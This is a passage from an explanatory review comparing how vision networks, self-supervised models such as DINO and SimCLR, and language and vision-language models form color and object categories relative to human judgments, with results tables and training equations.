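The two kinds of autoencoder may learn different things. An ordinary autoencoder can succeed by compressing and copying its input picture, while a masked one has to infer missing patches, which would be easier if it could identify what they belong to, such as a lawn or a red car. The studies also differed in their network designs, pictures, human data and methods of reading out the result. Running an ordinary and a masked autoencoder of the same design through both tests would narrow down the cause.

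### Networks and people judging which colors are similar

Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023) found a less favorable result in *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*. They asked 100 people which of two pairs of color tiles was more similar, then measured how often each network matched the majority's answer. Guessing would match it half the time.

| Method | All 200 comparisons | 96 with only disputed pairs | 104 with at least one undisputed pair |
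|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, object labels | 46.5% | 38.5% | 53.8% |
| Convolutional network, object labels | 56.5% | 40.6% | 71.1% |
| Convolutional network, artistic style | 66% | 54.1% | 75.0% |
| Wavelet algorithm | 71% | 66.6% | 76.9% |

The wavelet algorithm, which isn't a neural network, applies a fixed set of filters that resemble some processes in human vision. It did nearly as well when it received colors in RGB. Distances in a color space designed to match human perception matched the majority judgment in 73 percent of these comparisons, so even a good model of human color vision often failed to match it.

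The choice of tiles makes the convolutional network look worse than it would on random colors. Nadler and colleagues chose 140 of the 200 pairs of tiles because the wavelet algorithm and this network strongly disagreed about them. When at least one of the two pairs was undisputed, the network was right 71 percent of the time. But selection can't fully explain the network's poor results, since the vision transformer played no part in the selection and did even worse. On a separate set of plain colored squares, similarity in the convolutional network correlated at only 0.5 with perceptual color similarity, compared with 0.95 for the wavelet algorithm. The network represented red, green and blue squares as too similar, and some greens and yellows as too different.

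Nadler and colleagues compared a network's activity directly, weighting every unit equally. De Vries and colleagues and Akbarinia trained an extra layer, which could give more weight to the units that carry useful information about color. A network can therefore have roughly human borders between color categories without placing all colors at roughly human distances from one another.

According to Igali and Shamoi, Wickramanayaka and Oizumi (2025) compared sixteen networks with human judgments of color similarity and found that CLIP came closest to the fine structure of those judgments. The comparison used representational similarity analysis and a stricter method, Gromov-Wasserstein alignment, which *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) had applied to people and language models.

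An ordinary correlation assumes that we know which point in the network belongs to which color. Gromov-Wasserstein alignment has to work this out from the distances alone. It looks for the matching Γ that minimizes

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

where D_ij is the distance between colors i and j for people, D′_kl is the distance between points k and l in the network, and Γ_ik is the weight with which color i is matched to point k. The score is the share of colors that end up matched to themselves. Suppose three colors lie on a line, with the first two 1 unit apart and the last two 2 units apart. Only one matching fits another set with the same distances. If four colors are evenly spaced around a ring, however, every rotation fits equally well and the method can't tell red from green. A high score therefore requires that the network reproduce the irregularities of human color similarity, and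 a generally circular arrangement isn't enough.

CLIP's lead here doesn't necessarily conflict with the masked autoencoders' lead on COLIBRI, since a network can do well on one comparison and not the other. The comparison here used judgments of how similar colors look, while the COLIBRI comparison used a model of how people name colors and removed the effect of color distance.

### What language changes in a network's color categories

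CLIP was trained on captions that contain color words, which may be why its vision part divides colors more like people do. In one of Akbarinia's examples, a middle layer of a network divided a picture of a rainbow much as a person would, except that it classified almost all the pink as purple. When the language part was included, pink and purple were separate. Words could be creating a border that vision lacks, or strengthening a faint one that is already there.

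*Alignment and Refinement* (Gokan and Shapiro, 2026) gives some support to the second view. Gokan and Shapiro compared 21 networks, some trained only on pictures and others on pictures and language, using patches that differed only in hue. They used how well each layer distinguished neighboring hues to estimate which hues were most typical of a category. In the first layer, both kinds of network had categories centered on cyan, magenta and yellow, which the researchers attribute to efficient coding of the input. Networks trained with language had color categories similar to one another's after very little training, and their categories changed less from layer to layer. Language amplified small distinctions already present in the other networks rather than adding new categories. So far the researchers have published only a conference abstract, which gives no figures for the size of these effects.

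Some of the category borders in early layers may have more to do with how computers store images than with the colors of objects. These layers have categories at cyan, magenta and yellow, the colors produced by mixing two of the three RGB channels at full strength, and few languages have basic color terms centered on cyan or magenta.

In *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* (Tomasello, Shaman and colleagues, 2026), words had a more direct effect. The network is modeled on 12 areas of the human brain, and its connections strengthen when the units they link are active together. It first learned two shades of blue and two of green without words. The team then made two copies. The "English" copy learned one word for both blues, while the "Russian" copy learned separate words for light and dark blue, as in Russian. Both learned a single word for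 the greens.

Afterward, the two blues produced similar activity in the English copy and distinct activity in the Russian one. A shared word increased the number of units that responded to both shades, and separate words limited this overlap. The team repeated the simulation with 16 networks that started from different random states. The simulation shows how a word could make a network's responses to two neighboring colors more or less similar when the network already distinguishes them. But the colors were patterns of active units that the researchers had designed to overlap, not photographs. There were also only two shades of each color, so the network had no continuous range of blues in which to place a border.

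## Object categories found by vision models without labels

Many of the networks in the color studies had learned from object labels or captions, so their training data already reflected people's judgments about which pictures belong together. Self-supervised networks learn from the pictures alone. They still form similar representations of photographs that show the same kind of object, and an algorithm that groups photographs by this similarity can recover much of ImageNet's division into 1,000 classes.

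### Matching two crops of one photograph

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, short for self-distillation with no labels. Distillation normally means training a small student network to reproduce the outputs of a larger, already trained teacher network. In DINO, the two networks have the same design, and the teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student.

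Each training step starts with a photograph. The program cuts out two large crops, each covering more than half of the picture, and several small ones, and it randomly changes their colors and blurs them. The student receives all the crops, and the teacher receives only the large ones. Each network turns a crop into a long list of numbers, and a softmax turns the list into probabilities. The positions in this list have no assigned meaning. Training adjusts the student to reduce

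L = −Σ P_t(x)_k log P_s(x′)_k

where P_t(x)_k is the probability that the teacher gives to position k for a large crop x, and P_s(x′)_k is the student's probability for a different crop x′ of the same photograph. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree. A student that receives only a dog's ear therefore has to produce the output that the teacher gave for most of the dog.

After each step, the teacher's weights θ_t move slightly toward the student's weights θ_s:

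θ_t ← λ θ_t + (1 − λ) θ_s

λ starts at 0.996, so the teacher keeps 99.6 percent of its old weights at each update. Copying the student's weights directly into the teacher made training fail.

The two networks could also match perfectly by giving the same output for every picture. DINO prevents this with two changes to the teacher's outputs. Centering subtracts their running average, so that no position can dominate for all pictures. Centering alone would push the teacher toward equal probabilities everywhere, so DINO also uses a low softmax temperature, which concentrates the probability on fewer positions. If both networks output 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a teacher with a temperature of 0.04 puts 92 percent of the probability on the first position, while a student with a temperature of 0.1 puts 67 percent there.

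### Pushing other photographs away

Contrastive methods prevent the same failure by comparing different photographs. SimCLR, which Ting Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes two altered versions of every photograph in a large batch. For version i, whose partner is j, the loss is

ℓ = −log [ exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ exp(s_ik/τ) ]

where s is the similarity between two outputs, τ is a temperature, and the sum runs over every version k in the batch except i itself. The loss falls when the partners become more similar and everything else becomes less similar.

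Suppose a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner, 0.6 to a picture of another dog and 0.1 to a picture of a car. With a temperature of 0.1, the partner contributes 88 percent of the sum, and the loss is 0.13. Training pushes the other pictures away in proportion to their contributions, so it pushes the other dog away about 150 times as hard as the car. Contrastive training therefore directly pushes pictures of dogs apart, yet they still end up closer to each other than to pictures of cars.

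### Why different dogs end up close together

Neither method uses any information about which photographs show the same kind of thing. The grouping probably arises because different dogs have similar parts. If one dog's ear looks almost the same as another's, a network will give crops of the two ears almost the same output. Training pulls the output for each ear toward the output for the dog it came from, and because the ears' outputs are already close together, the two dogs' outputs move closer too. The network could keep them apart by memorizing tiny differences between the ears, but the random blurring and recoloring remove many of those differences.

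The same process can connect photographs that have similar backgrounds. Two photographs of dogs on similar sofas have more crops in common than a photograph of a dog on a sofa and one of a dog on a beach. This may be why the agents in the study by Dessì's team, which also learned from altered views, had a word for dogs indoors.

Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, tested which parts of DINO's training matter by training networks of the same design on ImageNet and varying only the crops and the training task. One test checked whether a network could match a point on an object, such as a particular part of an animal, to the same part in a picture of another object of the same kind. The other test identified what a new picture showed by using the labels of the ImageNet pictures that the network represented most similarly.

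| Training | Correct part found | Correct ImageNet class |
|---|---|---|
| Two large crops of one photograph | 31.2% | 72.4% |
| Same, plus eight small crops | 32.0% | 79.1% |
| Same, plus predicting hidden patches | 42.5% | 80.4% |
| One large crop and eight small ones | 10.6% | 47.0% |
| One region with four sets of color and blur changes | 20.1% | 22.4% |
| Crops from different photographs of one class | 7.3% | 31.0% |
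| Predicting hidden patches only | 6.8% | 1.8% |

Two large crops were enough to produce most of the result. Changing the colors of a single region worked much worse. This fits the shared-parts explanation, because training that way never connects a dog's ear with the rest of the dog.

The poor result for crops from different photographs is surprising, because Sunagad and colleagues used ImageNet's labels to choose those pairs. Class information can't be harmful in itself, since networks trained directly on the labels reach almost 80 percent on the same kind of test. Sunagad and colleagues conclude that the crops must come from the same photograph, but they tested only DINO's training method, and other methods may be able to use pairs from different photographs.

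### DINOv2 and DINOv3

DINOv2 added a task in which the student receives a crop with some patches hidden and has to match the teacher's outputs for those patches. The teacher receives the complete crop. DINOv2 also learned from 142 million selected photographs instead of ImageNet's 1.3 million. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of photographs to about 1.7 billion and the number of weights in the network from 1.1 to 6.7 billion.

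At this size, long training had a side effect. The network kept getting better at recognizing the main object but worse at tasks such as outlining it, because patches that had nothing to do with each other became similar. The team corrected this with a loss that compares the network with an earlier version of itself:

‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

Each row of X_S is the current network's output for one patch, and X_G contains the earlier version's outputs. The products give the similarities between all pairs of patches. The outputs can therefore change, as long as the same patches remain similar to each other.

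In 2021, the best small DINO network correctly classified 78.3 percent of new ImageNet pictures by comparing them with labeled ones, while SimCLR, which used a different design, reached 60.7 percent. Newer models score higher, with a linear probe reaching 87.3 percent on DINOv2 and 88.4 percent on DINOv3. SigLIP 2, which learned from captions, reaches 89.1 percent, so captions now add very little for this task.

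### From similar pictures to categories

A network can get any of these scores without having divided pictures into 1,000 groups. In the nearest-neighbor test, the experimenters freeze the network and store its outputs for ImageNet's training pictures. For a new picture, they find the stored outputs most similar to its own, usually 20, and predict its label by a vote among the human labels of those pictures. A network that put dogs indoors and dogs outdoors in two distant groups could get a perfect score, because the nearest neighbors of any dog would still be dogs.

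Clustering is a better test because it uses no labels until scoring. In *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles*, Baydar and Akbas (2025) trained 50 small classifiers on the outputs of a frozen DINOv2 network. Each classifier learned to put a picture in the same group as its close neighbors. Baydar and Akbas then combined the 50 groupings into one and trained a final classifier to reproduce it. They scored the result by matching each cluster to one human class, using the pairing that gave the highest accuracy.

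They also repeated the first stage with neighbors chosen by human label, to see how well the procedure could work if DINOv2's similarities matched human classes perfectly.

| Dataset | Human classes | Full method | First stage, neighbors chosen by label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | 88.1% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR20 | 20 | 74.2% | 97.1% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 70.4% | 81.2% |

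CIFAR20 contains the same pictures as CIFAR100, but people merged the 100 classes into 20 broader ones. Accuracy was 14 points lower on CIFAR20, even though there were fewer groups to recover. The broad class for outdoor scenes, for example, includes clouds, forests, mountains and the sea, which don't look much alike. The procedure could form such groups when neighbors were chosen using labels, so the main obstacle was that DINOv2 doesn't represent these pictures as similar. Broad human categories seem to depend more on what people know about things than on how they look.

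For animals, learning without labels can be an advantage. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) compares five networks using the V-measure, which is 1 if every cluster contains one kind of animal and every kind stays in one cluster. The two networks trained without labels, DINOv3 and DINOv2, averaged 0.82 and 0.77. The three trained on pictures with text, including BioCLIP 2, which was made for biology, averaged between 0.60 and 0.65.

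### What the number of clusters decides

Baydar and Akbas gave their algorithm the number of human-defined classes in each dataset, as is normal in the field. *LevelFirst* (2026) notes that methods of this kind take the number of clusters as input and are scored against a single set of labels. It proposes letting a user choose how fine the groups should be.

The number of clusters matters because the same similarities can support several reasonable divisions. Suppose an algorithm sorts 100 photographs into four clusters: 30 dogs indoors, 20 dogs outdoors, 30 cats indoors and 20 cats outdoors. No cluster mixes dogs with cats, but if the human classes are "dog" and "cat" and each can be paired with only one cluster, accuracy is at most 60 percent. If the algorithm has to form two clusters, it may group the photographs by animal and score 100 percent, or by place and score 50 percent.

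A category system is human partly because of its level of detail. If an algorithm is given the number of human categories, its results can't show whether the network's own similarities favor that level. An algorithm set to form 1,000 groups still has to determine how many to use for dogs, but Baydar and Akbas also adjusted the training to use all groups about equally often. This suits datasets in which people collected similar numbers of pictures for every class, but it would suit most collections of everyday photographs less well.

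Some methods find the number of clusters themselves. *Converge to Surprise* (2026) reports averages of 10.1 and 10.2 clusters for two sets of handwritten digits and 11.2 for a set of clothing pictures, each of which has ten human-defined classes. These pictures are small and simple, and ten digits differ in shape more clearly than a thousand kinds of object do. *SiamMM* (2025) describes a method that starts with too many clusters and merges them during training. On a smaller version of ImageNet, it ended with almost as many clusters as there were human-defined classes. Accuracy rose as the number of clusters fell toward the human number, but the network was also still learning, so the lower number may not have caused the improvement.

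### Discovering new categories next to known ones

In generalized category discovery, the algorithm receives labels for some classes and has to sort unlabeled pictures that may belong to these classes or to new ones. This is closer to the situation of a child who knows the word "dog" and sees a fox. However, *Adaptive Part Learning for Fine-Grained Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) defines the task as sorting only, so the algorithm never has to name the new kinds.

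*Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) describes a harder version of the task, in which new classes arrive in several stages. With DINOv2, its method correctly sorted 76 percent of pictures from the newest classes and 89 percent from the earlier ones in a set of 100 ImageNet classes. For bird species, which look more alike, the figures were 60 and 71 percent.

The ImageNet result is weaker evidence of discovery than it seems. Switching from DINO to DINOv2 hardly improved it, and the researchers suspect that both networks had already learned a lot from these images in training. If so, the classes were new to the sorting algorithm but not to the network that supplied the similarities.

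### Learning from a child's point of view

ImageNet photographs are very different from what a child sees, so Emin Orhan, Vaibhav Gupta and Brenden Lake trained self-supervised networks on head-camera video from individual children. In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), they ask whether children could learn basic visual categories with general learning mechanisms or need more specific built-in preferences.

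The trained networks supported accurate classification, including of new examples of a category, and handled natural changes in how an object looked. The video thus gave them enough information for a classifier to learn the categories from labels, but their representations didn't strictly correspond to abstract categories.

This is good evidence that a model can learn useful visual features without millions of carefully chosen photographs. It is weaker evidence about how children acquire categories, because the test used labels to draw the category boundaries. A child's view also isn't a random sample of the world, because children turn toward things that interest them and pick them up, and their parents choose many of the objects in the home.

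### Where people and networks judge similarity differently

A network that recovers ImageNet's classes can tell a cat from a dog, but it may not represent cats as more like dogs than like cushions. The odd-one-out task tests this directly by asking which of three objects is least like the other two. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million choices that people had made among pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. People often disagree, for example about a knife, a table and a candelabra, so even a perfect predictor would match only 67.2 percent of individual choices, while guessing would match a third.

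The last column of the table gives results after a linear probe had learned from human choices how to reweight the network's features. The experimenters tested the probe on objects that weren't in its training data.

| Network | Learned from | Correct ImageNet class | Odd one out | Odd one out, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Photographs, contrastive | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| SwAV | Photographs, not contrastive | 74.9% | 42.3% | 51.8% |
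| Jigsaw | Putting shuffled pieces in place | 48.6% | 39.6% | 50.1% |
| AlexNet | Object labels | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| NASNet-L | Object labels | 80.8% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Captions | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| Human ceiling | | | 67.2% | 67.2% |

SimCLR gets about 41 percent of the way from guessing to the human ceiling, and 68 percent with the probe. Its features therefore contain much of the information behind human choices, but SimCLR weights that information differently than people do.

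Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a network's size and architecture had almost no effect on how closely it matched people, while its training objective and data had a large effect. NASNet-L is far better than AlexNet at recognizing ImageNet objects but only about one point closer to people. SimCLR and SwAV have the same architecture and learned from the same photographs, yet their match to people differs by five points. The researchers credit SimCLR's contrastive objective, which pushes different pictures apart, because another contrastive method also beat three methods that don't do this. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the networks came from different research groups and differed in other training details.

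More varied training data helped most when the probe was used. With it, networks trained on captions or on billions of labeled pictures reached 60 to 61.5 percent. But among the caption networks, going from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures made little difference, and the team doubts that still more data would close the gap. Networks matched people well on food and animals but poorly on concepts related to sports or royalty. People group a crown with a throne because they associate both with kings, a connection that is hard to infer from the objects' shapes.

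### Similarity at different levels

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) asked whether the gap depends on how closely related the objects are. They collected new odd-one-out choices for objects from very different categories (coarse), objects within one category (fine), and sets in which two objects share a category and the third doesn't.

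On coarse choices, a network trained on object labels matched people only 36.1 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. DINOv2 had the highest match of the networks tested, at 57.4 percent, while people agreed with each other 61.9 percent of the time. On fine choices, DINOv2 matched people 57.7 percent of the time and the original DINO 62.9 percent, while people agreed with each other 65.9 percent of the time.

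The researchers conclude that networks represent similarity among closely related things fairly well but fail to organize broader categories, such as living things. This conclusion fits the network trained on labels better than it fits DINOv2, which was 4.5 points below human agreement on coarse choices and 8.2 points below it on fine ones. The network trained on labels may have trouble with broad categories because ImageNet training treats all 1,000 classes as equally different. Mistaking a dog for a wolf is penalized as much as mistaking it for a bus, so the labels give the network no reason to group animals together.

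The team used human choices to adjust one network, had it make choices about many ImageNet pictures, and trained other networks, including DINOv2, to imitate those choices. Afterward, DINOv2 matched 68.6 percent of coarse choices. This is higher than the agreement among people because the score compares the network with the majority's choice, which is more predictable than a single person's. Its score on fine choices rose by only about 4.5 points. The larger gain on coarse choices supports the team's view that DINOv2 had been missing broad relationships, which the human judgments supplied.

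Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the properties behind the choices. They gave every object a score of zero or more on each dimension, and adjusted the scores until these predicted which two objects in a triple would be judged most similar. The method limits how many dimensions an object can score highly on, so each dimension tends to correspond to something recognizable, such as being food or being round. They found 68 dimensions for people, based on 4.7 million choices, and 70 for VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet labels.

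Two raters then judged whether each dimension was mainly about meaning or about appearance. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning. More of the network's dimensions were about appearance or mixed the two, such as one that combined "green" and "organic". Four other networks showed the same difference. VGG-16 was trained with labels, so a lack of labels can't be the only reason networks rely more on appearance than people do.

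### Human choices that remain without labels

ImageNet's pictures reflect human decisions about categories even when the labels are removed. People chose the 1,000 classes, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, and searched for photographs of each one. A network trained on the unlabeled pictures therefore receives many examples of each class and few pictures of anything else.

DINOv3 learned from a much wider range of pictures, but Siméoni and colleagues also selected them. They started with about 17 billion photographs from public Instagram posts. They used DINOv2 to group these by similarity and drew a balanced sample from the groups, so the older network partly determined which pictures the newer one learned from. They added photographs that resembled those in existing datasets, as well as some public datasets. One in ten training steps used only ImageNet pictures. They compared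 the effects of these choices in shorter training runs.

| Training photographs | Correct ImageNet class | Correct species (iNaturalist 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected from the Instagram collection | 80.1% | 70.1% |
| Balanced sample | 79.4% | 81.3% |
| Similar to existing datasets | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| Full mixture | 84.6% | 87.0% |

Models trained without this selection keep most of their ability to recognize ImageNet classes. Balancing the sample improved recognition of species but not of ImageNet classes. Adding pictures similar to those people had already collected for research did improve ImageNet recognition. Even the unselected photographs reflect human interests, since someone thought each was worth taking and posting.

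Photographers also tend to put the subject in the middle, which both of DINO's large crops include. A crop that covers more than half of a photograph's area must be more than half as wide and more than half as high as the photograph, so it always contains the center. If the photograph shows one dog in the middle, both large crops will contain part of the dog. But in a picture of a busy kitchen, one crop may show mostly a cup and the other mostly a chair, and training will still make the network's outputs for the two crops more similar. Crop size also affects which abilities the network develops. When Sunagad and colleagues gave both crops the same fixed size, the network recognized ImageNet classes best with crops covering 40 percent of the picture and found matching parts best with crops covering 60 percent.

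The random changes to each crop build in further assumptions. Recoloring trains the network to treat a red apple and a green one as the same thing, and cropping trains it to ignore position and size. These assumptions suit ImageNet, where few classes depend on color, but they would work poorly for separating ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Networks trained with recoloring still keep some color information, as DINOv2's partial match with human color naming showed, and Sunagad and colleagues cite evidence that networks need such changes less when they have more data.

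Labels also influence training through the researchers' decisions. Siméoni and colleagues kept the training settings constant so that they could continue training for as long as scores on later tasks improved. They also added a processing step that raised nearest-neighbor accuracy on ImageNet by 0.2 points and improved the outlining of objects. The network never receives the labels used to compute these scores, but the researchers use the scores to choose which version of the training to keep.

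## Color words in language models and vision-language models

A language model trained on text alone learns about colors only through words. But the people who wrote the text had seen colors, and their writing preserves much of what they know about which colors look alike. Tests of these models can therefore show how much of the human color system can be learned from text.

### How text can carry color similarity

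"Red" and "orange" both appear near "sunset", "rust" and "flames", while "blue" appears near "sky" and "sea". A model trained to predict words has to make similar predictions around "red" and "orange", which is easiest if it represents the two words similarly. It can also learn from direct comparisons in text, such as "teal is a greenish blue".

Web pages add a third source, hex codes, which specify a color by its amounts of red, green and blue. In #FF8000, red is at full strength, green at half and blue at zero, which makes orange. Many pages list such codes next to color names, so a model can learn which codes go with which names.

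Xie and Alanwar (2026) argue in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that text contains the relations among words but not the perceptual content that a reader's senses supply. They compare language models to people born blind, who learn a lot about animals' appearance from language, but learn the least about color.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, capture the relations between colors. They compared the distances between the models' representations of color words with the distances between the colors in the CIELAB color space, and also tested whether a linear mapping could connect the two spaces. They found a significant correspondence with both methods, and it was closer for warm colors than for cool ones. Part of that difference was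 related to how writers use the color words, such as how often they use them in fixed phrases.

Later models could answer questions, so researchers no longer had to look inside them. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two colors were, given only their hex codes. They averaged ten ratings per pair and correlated these averages with human ratings. The correlation was 0.84 for GPT-4 and above 0.6 for the other two models. When they used GPT-4's ratings to place the colors on a map, the colors formed the familiar color wheel.

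GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, so its score doesn't show how much a model can learn from text alone. Marjieh and colleagues therefore gave it the same colors in other forms.

| What GPT-4 received | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Hex codes | 0.84 |
| Names of the closest standard web colors | 0.79 |
| Pictures of the colors | 0.77 |
| Words that people associated with the colors | 0.53 |

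Names worked about as well as pictures, so the model can't have relied only on arithmetic on the codes. The human ratings came from a classic published study and may have been in its training text. But GPT-4 also reached 0.92 on newly collected ratings of musical pitch, so a model can score this high without having been trained on the answers.

### Naming the survey chips in English and Russian

Similarity alone doesn't determine a language's color boundaries, so Marjieh and colleagues also had people and models name the 330 World Color Survey (WCS) chips by choosing from 15 color names, in English or Russian. They used the adjusted Rand index to compare the resulting groupings. In English, GPT-4 scored 0.59 against people and GPT-3 scored 0.39, while the score between these participants and those in an earlier laboratory study was about 0.74. GPT-4's largest error was using "turquoise" for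 46 chips, when people used it for 15.

In Russian, GPT-4 scored 0.54 and divided blues and purples into lighter and darker categories, as Russian speakers do. The codes were the same in both languages, so a fixed preference for certain color boundaries can't explain why the answers changed with the prompt's language. GPT-4 must have learned much of each language's color system from people who use it.

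GPT-4's color naming got worse when the team replaced hex codes with CIELAB coordinates (roughly 67, 43 and 74 for the orange above), although its similarity ratings still formed a color wheel. A model can estimate how far apart two colors are from their coordinates, but people rarely write these coordinates next to color names. The decline suggests that the naming relied on pairs of codes and names in the training text.

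In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) ran a similar test on 39 models from six families. Each prompt gave the red, green and blue values of one chip as three numbers between 0 and 1 and asked for one of 14 English color terms. The model had no access to its earlier answers. Models that could process pictures also named the chips from plain colored squares.

Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model produced color systems close to that of English, with similar complexity and accuracy. English itself lies near the information bottleneck (IB) curve. Many other models had much simpler systems, and some small models produced no coherent categories, even though English color words are common in their training text. Pictures helped the smaller models but not the larger ones, and sometimes made the larger models' results worse.

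Larger models generally did better, as did models with instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good answers. Imel and Zaslavsky followed one model, Olmo 2, through its training. Its agreement with English color naming rose only slightly while it learned from up to 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then jumped within the first 1,000 steps of a second stage, which included instruction data. The model may have already learned the color categories but been unable to use them to answer a question.

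Two models had color systems that resembled Mayoruna, a WCS language with few color terms, more than English. Imel and Zaslavsky take this as a sign that models may have human-like color categories even when they fail to reproduce English ones. This evidence is weak on its own, because a simple system will often resemble at least one of the 110 WCS languages.

### Passing invented color words along a chain

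A model that names colors as English speakers do may be repeating what it has read, so Imel and Zaslavsky tested whether models would also develop efficient naming systems with invented words. They copied an experiment by Xu, Dowman and Griffiths in which chains of people passed along color terms that were random at first.

In the first generation, the model receives a list of colors, written as numbers and each paired at random with a made-up word such as "Tovo" or "Feglu". The prompt calls the numbers "features" and never mentions color. The model then labels all 330 chips, one at a time. The next generation learns from a random sample of these answers and has no other record of earlier generations. The sample contains six examples per available word, so a model with six words sees only 36 chips and has to generalize to the rest. Chains ran for up to 13 generations, as in the human experiment,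 and used either two to six words or 14.

Each generation is the same model, with the same weights, given a different list of examples in its prompt, whereas the neural agents in the experiments by Carlsson and colleagues started every generation with random weights.

The main experiment used the four large models that had done best at English naming.

| Model | Final systems | Compared with a nearest-neighbor learner, 14 words |
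|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | Efficient, across nearly the full range of human complexity | More efficient and more human-like |
| Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B | Efficient, but at the simple end of the human range | Less human-like |

All four models moved toward the IB curve, covering most of the distance within about four generations, and their systems became more similar to WCS languages. Gemini's systems were more efficient than those of the human chains and more similar to WCS languages. When Imel and Zaslavsky shifted Gemini's final systems around the hue circle, the systems became less efficient and less similar to WCS languages. This test was less conclusive for the other three models.

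The nearest-neighbor learner in the table gives each chip the word of the example with the closest red, green and blue values. It produces connected categories but has no bias toward efficient ones, so Gemini's advantage over it shows that Gemini did more than extend each word to chips with similar values.

Smaller models failed almost completely. In 19 of 20 chains, they ended up using a single word for all colors, and in the remaining chain they kept two words. A one-word system lies exactly on the information bottleneck (IB) curve, so those 19 chains would have looked successful if judged on efficiency alone.

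The three larger models that ended with simple systems may have had trouble using so many examples at once. With 14 words, the lesson contained 84 examples, and only Gemini sometimes recalled at least 80 percent of them. But with two to six words, all four models recalled about 80 percent or more, so poor recall probably isn't the whole explanation.

The drift toward simple systems resembles what happened to the neural agents when they learned from each other without playing a communication game. Those agents needed the game to keep their systems complex enough, but Gemini didn't, at least over 13 generations. Many chains from all four models first became more complex and then slowly simpler, so Gemini's systems might not have stayed as complex in longer chains.

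### A general preference or knowledge of colors

Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a human-like bias toward efficient categories and aren't merely imitating their training data. They leave open where the bias comes from. It could be a general tendency to form compact, informative groups, or the models could recognize the numbers as colors and draw on information about colors from their training data.

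The theory behind such chains can't separate these explanations. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analyzed learners who share the same expectations p(L) about which category systems L are likely. After a lesson d, a learner adopts a system L′ with probability p(L′|d), which follows from Bayes' rule. If the systems in one generation are distributed according to p(L), those in the next are distributed according to

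Σ_d p(L′|d) Σ_L p(d|L) p(L) = Σ_d p(L′|d) p(d) = p(L′)

Transmission therefore leaves the distribution unchanged once it matches the learners' expectations. Under suitable conditions, chains that start elsewhere move toward that distribution. But a language model's expectations include everything it learned in training. If they favor human color categories because the training text described them, the labels in the chain will reflect that too. The human chains have the same weakness, since the participants already knew color words.

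A test with circles instead of colors gives some support to a general preference. Gemini used four invented words to label 64 circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Over the generations, its categories became more compact and depended on both size and angle. People have no familiar set of names for these circles that the model could have copied. However, Imel and Zaslavsky haven't yet tested whether the categories also became more efficient, and they show only four chains.

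In the same test, however, Gemini had trouble when it received the circles as pairs of numbers, so the researchers switched to pictures. They suggest that color values are easier because people often write about them online, while no text connects the number pairs with how the circles look. If so, Gemini's success with color values depended partly on recognizing them, even though the prompt never mentioned color.

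The comparison with the nearest-neighbor learner is also inconclusive, because that learner measured distance in red, green and blue values, while the IB method measures it in CIELAB. Gemini may have done better because it had learned from text which colors look similar to people. Testing a nearest-neighbor learner that uses CIELAB distances would show how much of Gemini's advantage this explains.

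The most informative control would disguise the colors by rotating the whole CIELAB space by a random angle and shifting it, which would keep every distance between colors the same but make the coordinates unrecognizable. Researchers would first have to check that the model could learn simple labels for the new numbers. If its chains still reached efficient systems about as complex as human ones, knowledge of color names couldn't be the reason. If the chains collapsed, the original result more likely depended on recognizing the colors. Imel and Zaslavsky used CIELAB coordinates only for English naming, where all four models did worse, and ran the chains only with red, green and blue values.

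### What vision-language models call a patch of color

A vision-language model connects an image-processing network to a language model so it can describe pictures. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed 957 plain color samples to such models and asked for the name they would naturally use, collecting 100 answers per sample from each model. The abstract mentions five models, but the methods and results cover six, all with 7 to 9 billion weights.

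The team also tested the models on the 330 chips, allowing only one-word answers. It compared the answers for 111 typical examples of basic colors with names given by people. For the full set, it compared the answers with those of two computer models of human color naming, NICE and one by Robert Benavente and colleagues.

| Model | 111 typical chips | All 330 chips, NICE | All 330 chips, Benavente |
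|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4.1V | 100% | 78% | 76% |
| Molmo | 98% | 82% | 83% |
| JanusPro | 98% | 81% | 81% |
| InternVL2.5 | 94% | 74% | 70% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 88% | 64% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 | 83% | 65% | 65% |

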